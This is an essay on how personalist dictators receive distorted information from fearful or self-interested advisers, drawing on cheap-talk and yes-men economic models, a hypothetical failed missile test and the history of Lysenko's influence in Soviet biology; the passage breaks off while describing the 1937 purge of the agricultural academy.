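# Sycophantic Advisers and Distorted Information Under Personalist Rulers

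## Personalist rule and how information reaches a ruler

Personalist rule is government in which one person controls appointments, policy and the security services, and no party, army or court can reliably check him. Libya under Muammar Gaddafi and Iraq under Saddam Hussein are examples. Such a ruler sees very little of his country himself. He learns whether the harvest was good, whether a missile test worked and what neighbouring states intend from people who know he can dismiss, jail or kill them. Information distortion is any loss of accuracy between what someone in the state knows and what the ruler believes.

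Under institutionalized rule, by contrast, a party, a military body, a legislature or a set of laws constrains the leader, whether or not the state is a democracy. Collective leadership is an authoritarian version of this, in which several senior figures share power and can outvote or remove the leader. Argentina's junta overthrew General Roberto Viola in 1981 because he had opened a dialogue with union leaders and brought civilians into the cabinet, as Frantz and Ezrow recount in *The Politics of Dictatorship* (2011). Gaddafi had no group of colleagues with that power.

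A warning about advanced AI has to reach a personalist ruler through the same channels as reports on harvests and missiles. It is unclear whether he could recognise its dangers, or hear a warning from his own scientists about harm that has not happened yet.

### Coding personalist rule

In 1999 the political scientist Barbara Geddes sorted dictatorships into rule by a dominant party, rule by the military as an institution, and personalist rule, in which neither a strong party nor a unified military constrains the dictator. In 2014 *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, extended the scheme to 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010, adding monarchies, some rarer types and hybrids. A regime's label depends on who controls policy, the choice of leaders and the security apparatus.

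A government led by a general can be classified as either military or personalist. It counts as military rule if other officers can restrain him. If he personally runs the security apparatus and has had fellow officers jailed or killed, that is evidence that he is a strongman, and strongman rule is classified as personalist.

Fixed labels don't capture how rulers change while they are in office. The political scientist Milan Svolik objected that the categories overlap, and that giving a regime one label for its whole life makes it hard to say when a party dictatorship became one-man rule. In 2018 Geddes and her co-authors answered with an index that runs from 0 to 1 and can change every year. It measures how far a dictator has "personal discretion and control over the key levers of power".

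Escribà-Folch and Timoneda, in *Personalism in Dictatorships*, list the eight facts behind the personalism score. Four concern the party and civilian office: whether the leader makes office depend on personal loyalty, whether he founded a new support party after taking power, whether he controls appointments to the party's executive committee, and whether that committee is absent or simply approves his decisions. For the other four, which concern force, coders record whether he personally controls the security apparatus, promotes loyal officers or retires the rest, creates his own guard or paramilitary unit, and imprisons or kills officers without a fair trial. A statistical model combines the answers into a score, much as an examiner infers ability from answers to test questions. On average, the score rises quickly in a leader's first years and more slowly after about twenty.

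Several of the eight items are practices that make subordinates unreliable informants. This is one reason to expect rulers with high scores to receive bad information, though none of the items measures what a ruler knows.

Wright, in *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule*, goes further and treats party dominance, military rule and personalism as three separate dimensions. This helps in describing a ruler like Mao, who had both a powerful party and enormous personal authority. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, compared six indicators of personalism and found that they broadly agreed about Pinochet's Chile but were inconsistent about Mao's China. Across all autocracies, the correlations between pairs of indicators ranged from 0.12 to 0.46, whereas measures of autocracy itself correlate at 0.73 to 0.92. Claims about how personalist rulers behave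 therefore depend a good deal on which indicator one uses.

Personalism is also different from harshness. Blattman and colleagues count the Soviet Union after Stalin and China after Mao as fully autocratic but relatively institutionalized. They count Venezuela under Hugo Chávez as a partly competitive hybrid regime with highly concentrated power. They add that Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping have dismantled institutional checks in recent years. Even democracies vary in how personalist they are. *How Personalist Politics Is Changing Democracies* (2021) presents an index for 1991 to 2020 and reports a recent rise.

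### A failed weapons test

Suppose a personalist state is developing a missile that its ruler plans to use to threaten a neighbour in the spring. On the sixth test flight, the missile breaks up forty seconds after launch because engine vibration makes the guidance unit fail. For the ruler to learn that the missile does not work, someone has to record the fault, someone has to report it, every office between the test range and the palace has to pass the report on intact, and he has to believe it.

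Information may not be collected even when nobody lies. Finding a fault in a rocket, for example, takes vibration sensors and an engineer who can read them. If the head of the instrumentation group was purged last year and his successor was appointed for his loyalty and family connections, the successor is safer not ordering the sensors. Secrecy makes the problem worse. If the engine designers have the vibration data but the guidance team isn't cleared to see it, nobody has all the information needed to explain the fault.

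Rulers partly choose this ignorance. Egorov and Sonin (2024), in *Authoritarian Institutions*, describe two broad ways an autocrat can gather information. A free press gives him a source whose career and safety do not depend on the people it reports on, but it gives the public the same news, including news of his own corruption or incompetence. Secret services report only to him, but relying on them means giving them a share of his power and income. The press is hardly an option for a missile programme, so what he learns about it will come from people inside the state.

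Even a test director who has the sensors in place and reads them correctly may keep the result to himself. Frantz and Ezrow explain that advisers who depend entirely on the dictator withhold what he does not want to hear because they fear reprisal. Senior officials in party and military regimes have usually risen through the ranks, but a personalist ruler picks his own and can dismiss them just as easily. A director who got his post through loyalty probably has nowhere else to go.

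He also remembers that the man who ran the fifth flight later disappeared. That arrest may have had nothing to do with the flight, but the security service does not publish its reasons, so staying silent seems safer. A purge aimed at suspected plotters can therefore also suppress engineering reports.

Saying nothing is also risky, because wreckage is hard to hide, so the director may report the failure. He writes that the guidance unit failed under engine vibration and needs an eighteen-month redesign. The head of his institute writes a page saying that a guidance anomaly ended the flight early. The deputy minister's summary says that the flight confirmed the engine's performance and that guidance adjustments are under way. The minister tells the ruler that the programme is on schedule. Only this last statement is flatly false, but the ruler does not hear about the redesign.

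Small losses like these compound. If each of five offices independently passes a warning on at full strength four times out of five, the warning arrives intact about one time in three (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). Real offices are not independent, and a recent purge makes all of them more likely to soften a warning.

Some of the softening is sycophancy, agreement with a superior for advantage or safety. Some of it is incompetence, since a deputy minister appointed for his loyalty may not know that "vibration" was the important word. A ruler who knowingly appoints such a man is making the loyalty-competence trade-off, a choice between able subordinates who might betray him and safer ones who judge less well. The final summary is secret, so the test director never sees what became of his report and cannot correct the summary.

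The remaining problem is that a ruler may not believe accurate information when it reaches him. Suppose a security officer at the missile range reports to the palace through his own channel that the missile is useless, while the minister says that all is well. The ruler knows that the officer's service has been trying to take over the minister's factories. Geddes and colleagues observe that personalist rulers often keep their freedom of action by balancing competing groups against one another. A ruler who has made his subordinates rivals has reason to suspect that bad news from one of them is an attempt to undermine another.

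The ruler could ask an engineer with no stake in the dispute, but the purge removed the best ones and secrecy rules out foreigners. He also appointed the minister because he trusted him. If the last failure ended in confessions of sabotage, sabotage will seem the obvious explanation for this one too. He arrests the guidance team, and the next missile is launched with the same guidance unit.

A remedy for one of these failures may do nothing for another, so it matters which has occurred. Better sensors will not make a frightened director more willing to report bad news, and even a director who reports it will not help if the ruler takes him for a conspirator.

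### From Han Fei to the dictator's dilemma

Han Fei, a Chinese political thinker of the third century BCE, told rulers to assume that ministers serve their own interests. He advised a ruler to hide his wishes so that nobody could fit advice to them, and to judge each minister by comparing what he promised with what he delivered. He also wrote about the adviser's side, including the danger of misjudging what a king wants to hear. His rules make sense against flattery and softened reports, but a ruler who has learned to distrust everyone will also distrust an adviser who is right. The ruler also cannot compare promises with results until the results are known.

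*The Dictator's Dilemma* (Wintrobe 1998) starts from the premise that a dictator cannot use force or money to find out whether his people really worship him or do so because he commands it. Wintrobe's example is the emperor Nero, who was vain about his lyre playing. The Greek cities that held musical contests began sending him every prize for the lyre, and Nero concluded that only the Greeks knew how to listen. Wintrobe argues more generally that people tell a ruler less as they fear him more, and that the ruler has more reason to be afraid as he knows less.

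The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for this behaviour, in which people misstate in public what they want in private because they feel pressure to conform. It misleads both the ruler and other citizens. Someone who hates the regime might see a crowd cheering for it and conclude that nobody else shares his view.

Nicolae Ceauşescu, the communist ruler of Romania, walked onto a balcony in Bucharest in December 1989 expecting the usual applause and met jeers. He was dead within four days. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, open with that scene and then test Wintrobe's reasoning with a small model. A ruler is either popular or not, and neither he nor the opposition can observe which. Both see a public signal, such as a crowd. If he is popular the crowd always cheers. If he is unpopular it cheers anyway with probability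 *q*, and *q* rises with repression. Let *p* be the chance that he is popular, as everyone judges it beforehand. After a cheering crowd, that chance becomes

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

If *p* is 0.4, applause in a mild regime where *q* is 0.1 raises the ruler's estimate from 0.40 to 0.87, which can reassure him. In a harsh regime where *q* is 0.9, applause raises it only to 0.43, so he learns almost nothing from the crowd.

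A ruler who cannot tell whether applause is sincere must either call out the security forces, at some cost and perhaps against no threat, or stay put and risk an overthrow. Gehlbach and colleagues find that his choice depends on how repressive the state is. Where repression is light, applause is credible, the opposition stays at home and the ruler faces no dilemma. Where it is very heavy, the forces are already on the payroll and mobilising them adds little expense, so he does it whatever the crowd does. The danger arises at intermediate levels of repression, and only if the ruler was rather unlikely to be popular in the first place. There he bets that the applause is sincere while the opposition bets that it is not, as happened before Ceauşescu was overthrown.

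This corrects Wintrobe on an important point. Repression deprives a ruler of information, but it also makes opponents easier to crush, so more repressive rulers are not necessarily less secure. Wintrobe's claim about information still holds, and the same arithmetic applies to the invented missile. A report of success is informative only to the extent that a failure would have produced a different report.

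### What the evidence consists of

Dictatorships leave a thin public record. Geddes, Wright and Frantz point out in *How Dictatorships Work* that small groups usually make the decisions in informal settings, often in secret, and that such governments may deliberately publish inaccurate figures. Historians work instead from archives that an invading army captured or a later government opened, recordings of meetings, interviews with former officials, and leaks.

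These sources reveal some failures better than others. In a good archive, a researcher can compare an engineer's memorandum with the minister's summary and see how the summary softened it. Measurements that no one took and fears that no one wrote down leave no documents to compare. A ruler's disbelief shows up best in recordings and in the ruler's handwritten notes on reports.

Disasters attract far more study than successes. In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) offer a theory of how a rational dictator ends up in an "informational bubble". Their examples include Nicholas II entering the First World War, Hitler attacking the Soviet Union, Saddam invading Kuwait and General Leopoldo Galtieri seizing the Falklands. They concede that arguments can be found that justified each decision at the time, and they describe the evidence about Putin's own decision as anecdotal.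 All these cases are on the list because they ended badly. A ruler who read an accurate report and called off an invasion leaves historians much less to explain, and without such cases nobody can say how often bad news reaches a ruler. Galtieri also headed a junta, so his war cannot simply be counted as a failure of one-man rule.

The other recurring weakness of memoirs and testimony is that survivors blame the dead ruler, who cannot reply. Franz Halder, chief of the German army's general staff until 1942, published a pamphlet in 1949 that blamed Germany's defeat on Hitler's generalship. An official who testifies that he was afraid to speak also excuses the advice he did give. Documents written before the outcome was known therefore deserve more weight than memoirs.

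The motive can be at work while the ruler is still alive. Radtke's *War is Bad Advice* quotes Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, who said after defecting that he had left because Saddam chose inefficient ministers and advisers on a whim. Kamel may well have been right, but he had himself been Saddam's minister of military industries.

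## Why advisers mislead rulers: the formal models

The inefficient ministers Kamel complained of and the frightened test director would both leave a ruler misinformed, but for different reasons, which economists have modelled separately. They assume that everyone knows what he wants and pursues it sensibly, then look for an equilibrium, where neither ruler nor adviser could do better by changing only his own behaviour. This is a good way to study whether a clever ruler could escape the problem, but it leaves out vanity, ideology and wishful thinking, so it probably understates how badly informed some rulers are.

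### Vague advice from a biased adviser

Suppose a minister of armaments knows what share of the military budget the missile programme needs, a number between 0 and 1. The ruler knows only that every value is equally likely. He wants to grant exactly what the programme needs, while the minister, who likes running a large ministry, wants the grant to be 0.1 higher. The minister's advice is cheap talk, meaning that he can say anything without penalty and the ruler cannot check it when he hears it. Each man's loss is the square of the distance between the actual grant and the grant he would like.

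The minister cannot credibly name the exact figure. If the ruler took his numbers at face value, a minister who knew that 0.4 was enough would ask for 0.5. A ruler who expected this would subtract 0.1, so the minister would ask for 0.6, and so on. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that such advice can only take the form of ranges. The adviser reveals which of a few intervals the number lies in and nothing finer. (The theorem stands, although Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, had to repair faulty steps in its proof.)

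A little algebra gives the ranges. Let the minister say either "below *t*" or "above *t*". On hearing "below", the ruler grants the midpoint of that range, *t*/2, and on hearing "above" he grants (1 + *t*)/2. A minister who knows that the true figure is exactly *t* must be indifferent between the two grants, because otherwise ministers just to one side of the line would lie. His ideal grant is *t* + *b*, where *b* is his bias, so it has to lie halfway between them:

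*t* + *b* = (1 + 2*t*)/4, which gives *t* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

With a bias of 0.1, the dividing line is at 0.3. The minister can credibly say only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the ruler grants 0.15 or 0.65. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule for this case: each range must be longer than the one below it by 4*b*. A third range doesn't fit, because three would need a total length of more than 1.2 and the whole scale is only 1 long. At a bias of 0.25 the dividing line reaches zero, and from there on the minister can convey nothing.

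The ruler in this model is never fooled, because he knows the minister's bias and allows for it, but the advice he gets is vague. It still cuts his average squared error from 0.083, with no advice, to 0.031. The vagueness also hurts the minister, whose average loss is 0.041 but would be 0.01 if he could commit to telling the truth. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT lecture notes, that with losses of this kind both sides prefer the more informative equilibrium. They may not reach it, because there is always another equilibrium in which the adviser says nothing informative and the ruler ignores him.

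The direction of the bias matters when the subject is danger. Suppose an official wants the ruler to react 0.1 less strongly to a hazard than the ruler would if he knew its true size. This case mirrors the minister's, with the dividing line at 0.7. When the official raises the alarm, the ruler learns that the hazard is between 0.7 and 1, but when the official says that things are under control, it could be anywhere from 0 to 0.7. A sensible ruler would therefore learn more from this official's rare warnings than from his routine reassurance.

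Some advisers want the same outcome whatever the facts are, for instance that the missile programme should continue. Wolitzky notes that such an adviser cannot convey any information if the only choice is whether to continue. He may still be useful on a different question. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and wants the buyer to take either one. The seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and telling the buyer raises the chance of a sale from a half to two-thirds. Similarly, a minister who would always defend his programme might give an honest opinion on which of two engines to use in it.

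An adviser can be biased in this sense without being selfish. Colo and Pommey (2026) model an expert who cares equally about everyone and reports on a danger that many parties create together, such as climate change. Each party cares mainly about the harm to itself, so the expert wants it to reduce its contribution to the danger more than it would choose to, and it has reason to suspect him of exaggerating. They find that in large problems of this kind, the expert usually fails to inform anyone. A scientist who warns of harm to foreigners or later generations faces the same suspicion from a ruler who cares little about either.

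In theory, a ruler can learn the whole truth by consulting two advisers who both know it, through a scheme that Wolitzky calls "shooting the senders". Whenever their reports differ, the ruler takes an action that both advisers dread, so each tells the truth as long as he expects the other to. The scheme breaks down once honest advisers can see slightly different things, because the ruler then punishes them even though both told the truth. Lu (2017) requires the result to survive such differences and finds that the ruler gets only partial information, as he does from a single adviser. The ruler does best with advisers whose biases are small and point in opposite directions. A personalist ruler who plays factions against each other gets advisers with opposite biases, but those biases are probably not small.

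In laboratory versions of the game, people share less information as their interests diverge, as the theory predicts, but they often share more than the equilibrium allows. Hasani Balyani and colleagues review those experiments and find that language models also share more than the equilibrium allows. The models mostly announced the true figure plus their bias, so anyone who knew the bias could subtract it. Laboratory participants don't risk prison, as a dictator's advisers can, so the human results are limited evidence that those advisers would be as candid.

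The assumption most open to doubt is that the ruler and his adviser deal with each other only once. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) lets them meet repeatedly. If both care enough about the future, the ruler can learn a good deal even from an adviser with an enormous bias. His average squared error can fall to about 0.017, a fifth of what it would be with no advice. In return, he moves his decision part of the way towards what the adviser wants. But the adviser has to expect to stay in his post long enough to benefit, and he may not expect that under a ruler who purges his ministers.

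### Echoing the superior

In cheap-talk models, an adviser misreports only if he and the ruler disagree about what the ruler should do. But an engineer who doesn't care what the ruler decides may still misreport because of how his superior judges his work. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast 1993) showed how this happens in firms.

*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes a boss who needs to estimate some number. An employee can measure it, and the harder he works, the better his measurement. The boss has a rougher estimate of his own. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can only compare the employee's report with his own estimate, so he pays more when the two are close. This is reasonable up to a point, because both are estimates of the same number, and an employee who measured carefully will usually come closer to the boss's figure than one who guessed.

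If the employee has some idea of what the boss thinks, he can earn his bonus by moving his report towards that opinion.

A simplified version, which is not Prendergast's own, shows why stronger incentives make this worse. The engineer's tests tell him that the guidance unit needs 18 months of work, and he has heard that the minister thinks 6. Let *k* measure how heavily his career depends on being close to the minister's figure and *h* how much he dislikes misreporting. If both costs grow with the square of the distance, his best report is

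(6*k* + 18*h*)/(*k* + *h*).

When the adviser's career and his honesty matter equally to him (*k* = *h*), he reports 12 months. When his career matters five times as much, he reports 8. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to drop incentive pay altogether and accept some laziness to keep its workers honest. A personalist ruler cannot do this as easily, because his power to promote and ruin people is itself an incentive.

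The minister thinks an independent engineer has nearly confirmed his guess. Unless he corrects for the engineer's motive, he counts his own opinion twice. Prendergast also expects conformity to push organisations towards more centralised decisions, as one would expect if subordinates' reports add little to what the leader already believes.

The yes-man model depends on the truth never coming out. If the missile flies or fails next month, the minister can pay for accuracy instead of agreement. The model therefore fits long-range forecasts and rare hazards much better than it fits artillery production. Ewerhart and Schmitz argue in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that even without a later check, a well-designed contract can get both effort and truth out of the worker. That may be right for a firm, but an official has no court that can make a personalist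 ruler honor a contract.

An adviser may also hold back the truth to protect his reputation for loyalty. In *Political Correctness* (2001), the economist Stephen Morris studied an adviser who wants exactly what the decision-maker wants, but the decision-maker suspects that the adviser might always push in one direction. Suppose a ruler thinks nine advisers in ten are loyal. Loyal advisers find a serious fault in one plan out of five, while disloyal ones condemn every plan. If 100 advisers each judged a different plan, about 18 loyal ones and all 10 disloyal ones would condemn theirs. The ruler's confidence in an adviser who condemns a plan therefore falls from 90% to 64%. Praising the plan would have proved his loyalty. If events show that he was right, the ruler's confidence returns to 90% at best, because a disloyal adviser would have condemned that plan too.

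In Morris's model, a loyal adviser says nothing against a plan so that the ruler will listen to him about later ones. If he cares enough about his reputation, he conveys no information at all. Unlike a flatterer, he is trying to keep his influence for the ruler's good. The result depends on which bias the ruler fears. A ruler who worried mainly about flatterers would give honest advisers a reason to be too critical. Kim and Ryu's *Yes-Men and No-Men* describes a related case, in which a person defies an instruction so that others will think him able, since only he knows how good his information is. Wanting to seem able can therefore encourage the dissent that wanting to seem loyal discourages.

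### Safe but mediocre advisers

Egorov and Sonin's *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011) lets the ruler choose his advisers, unlike the models discussed so far. Gehlbach, in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, calls it the first model of the loyalty-competence trade-off in autocracies. One of the two later described it in The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013) as a "toy model", good for showing roughly how something works but of little use for precise forecasts. In March 2026 Egorov and Sonin built a version of it into a longer account of how regimes decay, with the invasion of Ukraine as their motivating example.

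In the 2026 model, a ruler faces a challenger. The ruler is vulnerable with probability *q*, but he does not know whether he is. He can take a costly precaution, which always saves him. Without it, he falls if he is vulnerable. Before deciding, he asks an adviser, whose competence *θ*, between a half and one, is the probability that he reads the situation correctly. An adviser who reports honestly earns a wage *w* if the ruler survives, and one who lied suffers a punishment *π*. If the ruler falls, the challenger gives the adviser a reward *R*. Some advisers are closer to the challenger than others, and the ruler cannot see how large *R* is.

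Suppose the adviser sees signs of danger. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the danger is real is

*P* = *qθ* / (*qθ* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *θ*)).

If he reports it, the ruler takes the precaution and survives, and the adviser collects *w* for certain. If he says that all is well, the ruler does nothing. The adviser then receives *R* with probability *P* and suffers *π* with probability 1 − *P*. He betrays the ruler when *PR* − (1 − *P*)*π* is greater than *w*. Rearranged, this means whenever *R* exceeds

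*R*\* = *w* + [(1 − *q*)(1 − *θ*) / (*qθ*)] (*w* + *π*).

With a wage of 1, a punishment of 4 and a one-in-five chance that the ruler is vulnerable, *R*\* is about 3.2 for an adviser of competence 0.9 and about 14.3 for one of competence 0.6. The more competent adviser is much cheaper to buy because when he sees danger, it is real 69% of the time, so he can be fairly confident that the ruler will not survive to punish him. When the less competent adviser sees danger, it is real only 27% of the time, which makes lying a bad gamble. Threats don't solve this, since they frighten only advisers who think the ruler might survive. At a competence of 0.99, *R*\* is 1.2, barely above the wage.

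The adviser in this model lies because he wants the ruler to fall, unlike a sycophant, who needs the ruler to stay in power and keep rewarding him.

Suppose the challenger has offered seven advisers in ten more than 3.2 and one in twenty more than 14.3. The ruler falls in 14.6% of challenges with the able adviser, nearly always because the adviser lied, and in 8.6% with the mediocre one, nearly always because of an honest mistake. But the mediocre adviser also raises many false alarms, so the ruler takes the precaution 42% of the time instead of 8%. The able adviser is the better choice if losing power is five times as bad for the ruler as taking one precaution, but the mediocre one is better if it is six times as bad. Egorov and Sonin prove the general result that the ruler picks a less competent adviser when the stakes are higher.

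Past repression makes losing power more dangerous for a ruler. Executing a defeated opponent makes the next challenge less likely, but it also gives the ruler a permanent reputation for killing rivals. Whoever eventually defeats him will expect him to kill again if he returns to power, and will therefore kill him first. Because losing power now means death rather than retirement or exile, he replaces able people with safe ones. Egorov and Sonin call this condition "degenerate autocracy" and find, surprisingly, that more effective repression within it leads to less competent advisers.

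If those who lose power struggles expect to live, however, the stakes stay low and rulers can risk having good advisers. Egorov and Sonin cite nineteenth-century Mexico, where 17 of 54 leaders held office more than once and General Santa Anna returned at least five times. But a repressive equilibrium also always exists, because a ruler who expects his successor to kill him whatever he does has nothing to lose by killing his rivals first.

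The model implies that a ruler may start out with brilliant advisers and end with poor ones. Francisco Franco of Spain looks like an exception, since he brought in capable economic reformers in 1957, almost two decades into his rule. Egorov and Sonin reply that repression had already fallen steeply by then. They also find that a ruler can safely appoint abler people to a council than as a single adviser, because a would-be traitor has to worry about what the other members will report. Even so, the ruler chooses less competent council members when the stakes are higher.

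This model accounts only indirectly for the disasters it is meant to explain. Egorov and Sonin write that the historical blunders they list happened because inner circles failed to warn of the likely consequences, not because of treason. In the model, a ruler picks people who can't judge whether he is about to lose power. Those people will also be unable to judge whether an invasion will succeed, but only if the two abilities go together. A ruler could employ an excellent physicist with little fear if the physicist had no skill at palace politics. The trade-off should therefore be sharpest among generals, security chiefs and close political advisers, and weaker among technical experts who have no way to help a rival.

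Gehlbach and two co-authors question a different assumption, that the threat to a ruler comes from an outside challenger and the adviser can do no more than help that challenger. In their model the adviser himself may seize power. An incompetent ruler then does best with no regular deputy, like Idi Amin of Uganda, who often served as his own defence minister. Most rulers choose someone neither too weak nor too strong, as Stalin did with Vyacheslav Molotov. A very able ruler can choose a very able deputy. Gehlbach's example is Kemal Atatürk of Turkey, who relied on İsmet İnönü for most of his rule. Gehlbach regards such partnerships as rare, but they suggest that one-man rule doesn't automatically produce incompetent advice.

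### Silence about rare accidents

Fear of punishment can lead advisers to mislead a ruler even when they are not conspiring and agree with the ruler about policy. The invented figures below show why fear affects reports of rare hazards differently from reports of common ones.

Suppose an official at a chemical plant knows of a fault that could cause a serious accident, and he expects to stay in his post for three more years. If he keeps quiet and the accident happens in that time, there is a 50% chance that he takes the blame and his career is ruined, which counts as a loss of 10 units. If he warns his superiors, there is a 60% chance that they disbelieve him and treat him as an alarmist, a loss of 3 units. If they believe him, he loses nothing.

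If he warns, he therefore loses 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 on average. If he stays silent, his expected loss depends on the risk of an accident. At a risk of 5% a year, the chance of an accident within three years is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. His expected loss from silence is then 0.14 × 0.5 × 10, or about 0.7, so he keeps quiet. At 40% a year, the three-year chance is 78% and his expected loss from silence is 3.9, so he warns. He switches from silence to warning at a yearly risk of about 14%.

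A 5% yearly risk is large for the country, because a plant that runs for thirty years has a 79% chance of at least one accident. But if ten officials held the post in turn for three years each, every one of them would serve his own interests by saying nothing.

Short tenures are a large part of the problem. With the same 5% risk, an official who expected to stay nine years would be better off warning. Rulers commonly guard against coups by rotating officials so that none can build a power base, but this also makes it more likely that the accident will happen after an official has moved on.

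Harsher punishment does not reliably make officials speak up. If the ruler triples only the penalty for accidents, the expected penalty for silence at the 5% risk rises to 2.1 and the official speaks up. But a harsh ruler is likely to be harsh with alarmists as well, and if he triples both penalties, the official stays silent, as before. A smaller penalty for warnings that turn out to be wrong would help, as would a greater chance that someone believes the warning.

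The least realistic feature of this example is that the official cares only about himself. Many officials would be horrified by a deadly accident even if nobody blamed them. But conscience has a limited effect here, because a warning prevents the accident only if the official's superiors believe it, which they do 40% of the time. At the 5% risk, he would speak up only if he minded the accident itself nearly twice as much as he minded being punished for it. The example also assumes that if the accident follows a disbelieved warning, having given the warning neither protects him nor harms him further. In a country with independent courts, a written record of the warning might save him. Elsewhere, his superiors might want the record destroyed and him dead.

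Once an official has misreported, going back to the truth becomes harder. *The Dictator's Dilemma* (Putkaradze 2024), which takes its title from Wintrobe, models this problem. Suppose a province falls 30% short of its grain target and the governor reports a shortfall of 10%. The next year the harvest improves and the real shortfall is 25%. If the governor now tells the truth, the shortfall will appear to have more than doubled. He can't explain this without confessing to the earlier lie, so he goes on hiding 20 points and reports 5%.

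Putkaradze assumes that for this reason lies can grow but not shrink. In his model, the ruler governs effectively for a few months to a year. His government's performance then slowly deteriorates over many years, while he continues to receive reports that it is doing reasonably well. This result depends heavily on the assumption that lies cannot shrink. Putkaradze allows an exception when the lie is small compared with the ordinary variation in harvests, because a careful governor can then correct it in a good year without anyone noticing.

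## Lysenko and Soviet biology, 1928 to 1965

Trofim Lysenko, a Soviet agronomist, made promises about future harvests, whereas the governor in Putkaradze's model lies about one that has already failed. Stalin and then Nikita Khrushchev backed Lysenko for about thirty years. Lysenkoism means the state-backed rejection of genetics that he led, together with the associated farming methods. Accurate advice was easy to find, because biologists published it, argued for it at public meetings and put it in letters to the party leadership.

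### What Lysenko claimed

Winter wheat, which farmers sow in autumn, needs weeks of cold before it will flower. If they sow it in spring, it grows leaves but little grain. But if they first moisten the seed and keep it cold for some weeks, a treatment called vernalization, the wheat can ripen the same summer. Vernalization appealed to Soviet officials because hard winters often killed the autumn-sown crop. Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky (2019), in *Lysenkoism Against Genetics*, note that researchers in the United States, Russia and Germany had already studied the effect without finding that it raised yields.

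Lysenko also believed that the treated plants passed the change on to their offspring, so that a breeder could "retrain" winter wheat into spring wheat. This is the inheritance of acquired traits, or Lamarckism, after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste de Lamarck. Lysenko denied that genes existed. Geneticists held that a plant inherits genes, which sit on the chromosomes in its cells, and that good soil or a cold spell does not change those genes in the way a farmer wants. If two wheat plants have the same genes and one grows taller because of better soil, its seed will do no better than the other's. To get a better variety, a breeder has to cross plants with different genes or find a useful mutation, then select among the descendants for years.

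In 1947 Lysenko claimed that members of the same species do not compete with one another, although Darwin's theory of natural selection depends on such competition. He expected oak seedlings to help each other, so he recommended sowing acorns in dense clusters for the belts of trees that Stalin ordered across the dry southern steppe in 1948.

### Promises during a famine

Lysenko came from a peasant family, had taken a correspondence course in agriculture and was running a small unit at an experimental station in Azerbaijan in the late 1920s. *The Lysenko Controversy as a Global Phenomenon, Volume 1* (deJong-Lambert and Krementsov, 2017) describes how agricultural officials took up his laboratory procedure, vernalization, and promoted it across the country for crops from wheat to cotton. In November 1929 four leading plant scientists called vernalization promising and advised thorough testing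 before farms adopted it. In 1931 the government ordered its immediate use.

By then Stalin had forced the peasants into collective farms and the state was seizing their grain. About six million people died in the famine of 1932–33. In *Stalin och Lysenko*, the biologist Zhores Medvedev (2003) traces the conflict over genetics to a decree of August 1931, which cut the time allowed for breeding a new crop variety from ten or twelve years to four or five. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant scientist, and most geneticists thought the decree's targets were unrealistic. Lysenko said he could produce new varieties in two or three years.

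A breeder who truthfully said he needed ten years disappointed the ministry at once. Lysenko could promise faster results without immediate penalty because his deadline was still years away, and when it passed, he made a new promise.

Lysenko relied on questionnaires filled in by collective farms as evidence that vernalization worked, instead of trials that compared treated and untreated seed on the same land. Suppose the treatment does nothing, and the weather gives 50 farms a better harvest than last year and 50 a worse one. If 40 of the farms with better harvests return the form but only 10 of the others do, the ministry will read that the method succeeded on four farms in five. Farm managers also had good reason not to report failure, because the state had ordered the treatment and a poor result might suggest that they had soaked the seed badly or sabotaged it.

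Vavilov helped Lysenko rise. Roll-Hansen (2010), in *A lesson from Lysenkoism?*, notes that Vavilov saw promise in the early work on temperature and flowering, and was still defending Lysenko vigorously in the summer of 1935. Roll-Hansen adds that the state built its agricultural institutes too quickly to keep to the usual standards when hiring scientists. This probably left fewer people able to tell a promising laboratory effect from a proven farming method. Flattery was only part of the problem at first, because the best-qualified adviser also misjudged Lysenko.

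By 1935 vernalization had proved enormously laborious, and it reduced the share of seeds that sprouted. Huxley's *Revelations in science weismannism mendelism morganism and how it was fought* reports that the breeder Petr Konstantinov found vernalization raised yields only slightly, far less than Lysenko claimed. Lysenko blamed enemies for his failures.

Lysenko described the pressure on him at a Moscow conference in October 1939, in a speech translated in *Genetics in the Soviet Union* (Vavilov, Lysenko and Polyakov 1940). That January the authorities had given his academy two to three years to produce a rye that could survive in the snowless parts of the Siberian steppe, and three to five years to produce a Siberian winter wheat. He said that he would bear most of the responsibility if the varieties did not appear, and that he would welcome even a hint from the geneticists on how to meet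 the deadline. They had no method to offer. The impossible deadline made honest experts look unhelpful and gave Lysenko a reason to keep believing in a theory that implied the task was possible.

Vavilov told the same conference that the agriculture ministry was changing the methods of all its breeding stations on Lysenko's advice, without experimental data to justify the change. He asked that farms adopt only methods that had passed exact tests. An American journal published the translations in the summer of 1940 in the hope that they would dispel talk of political interference in Soviet science. The secret police arrested Vavilov that August.

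### The removal of critics

At a meeting of the agricultural academy in April 1937, Lysenko complained that its leaders gave his work poor support. Soon afterwards the authorities shot the academy's president and two deputies. Borinskaya and colleagues report that, in all, the authorities shot 12 of the academy's 52 full members between 1936 and 1938. Stalin's purge was killing officials in every branch of the state at the time, so these deaths cannot all be attributed to Lysenko. He became president of the academy in 1938.

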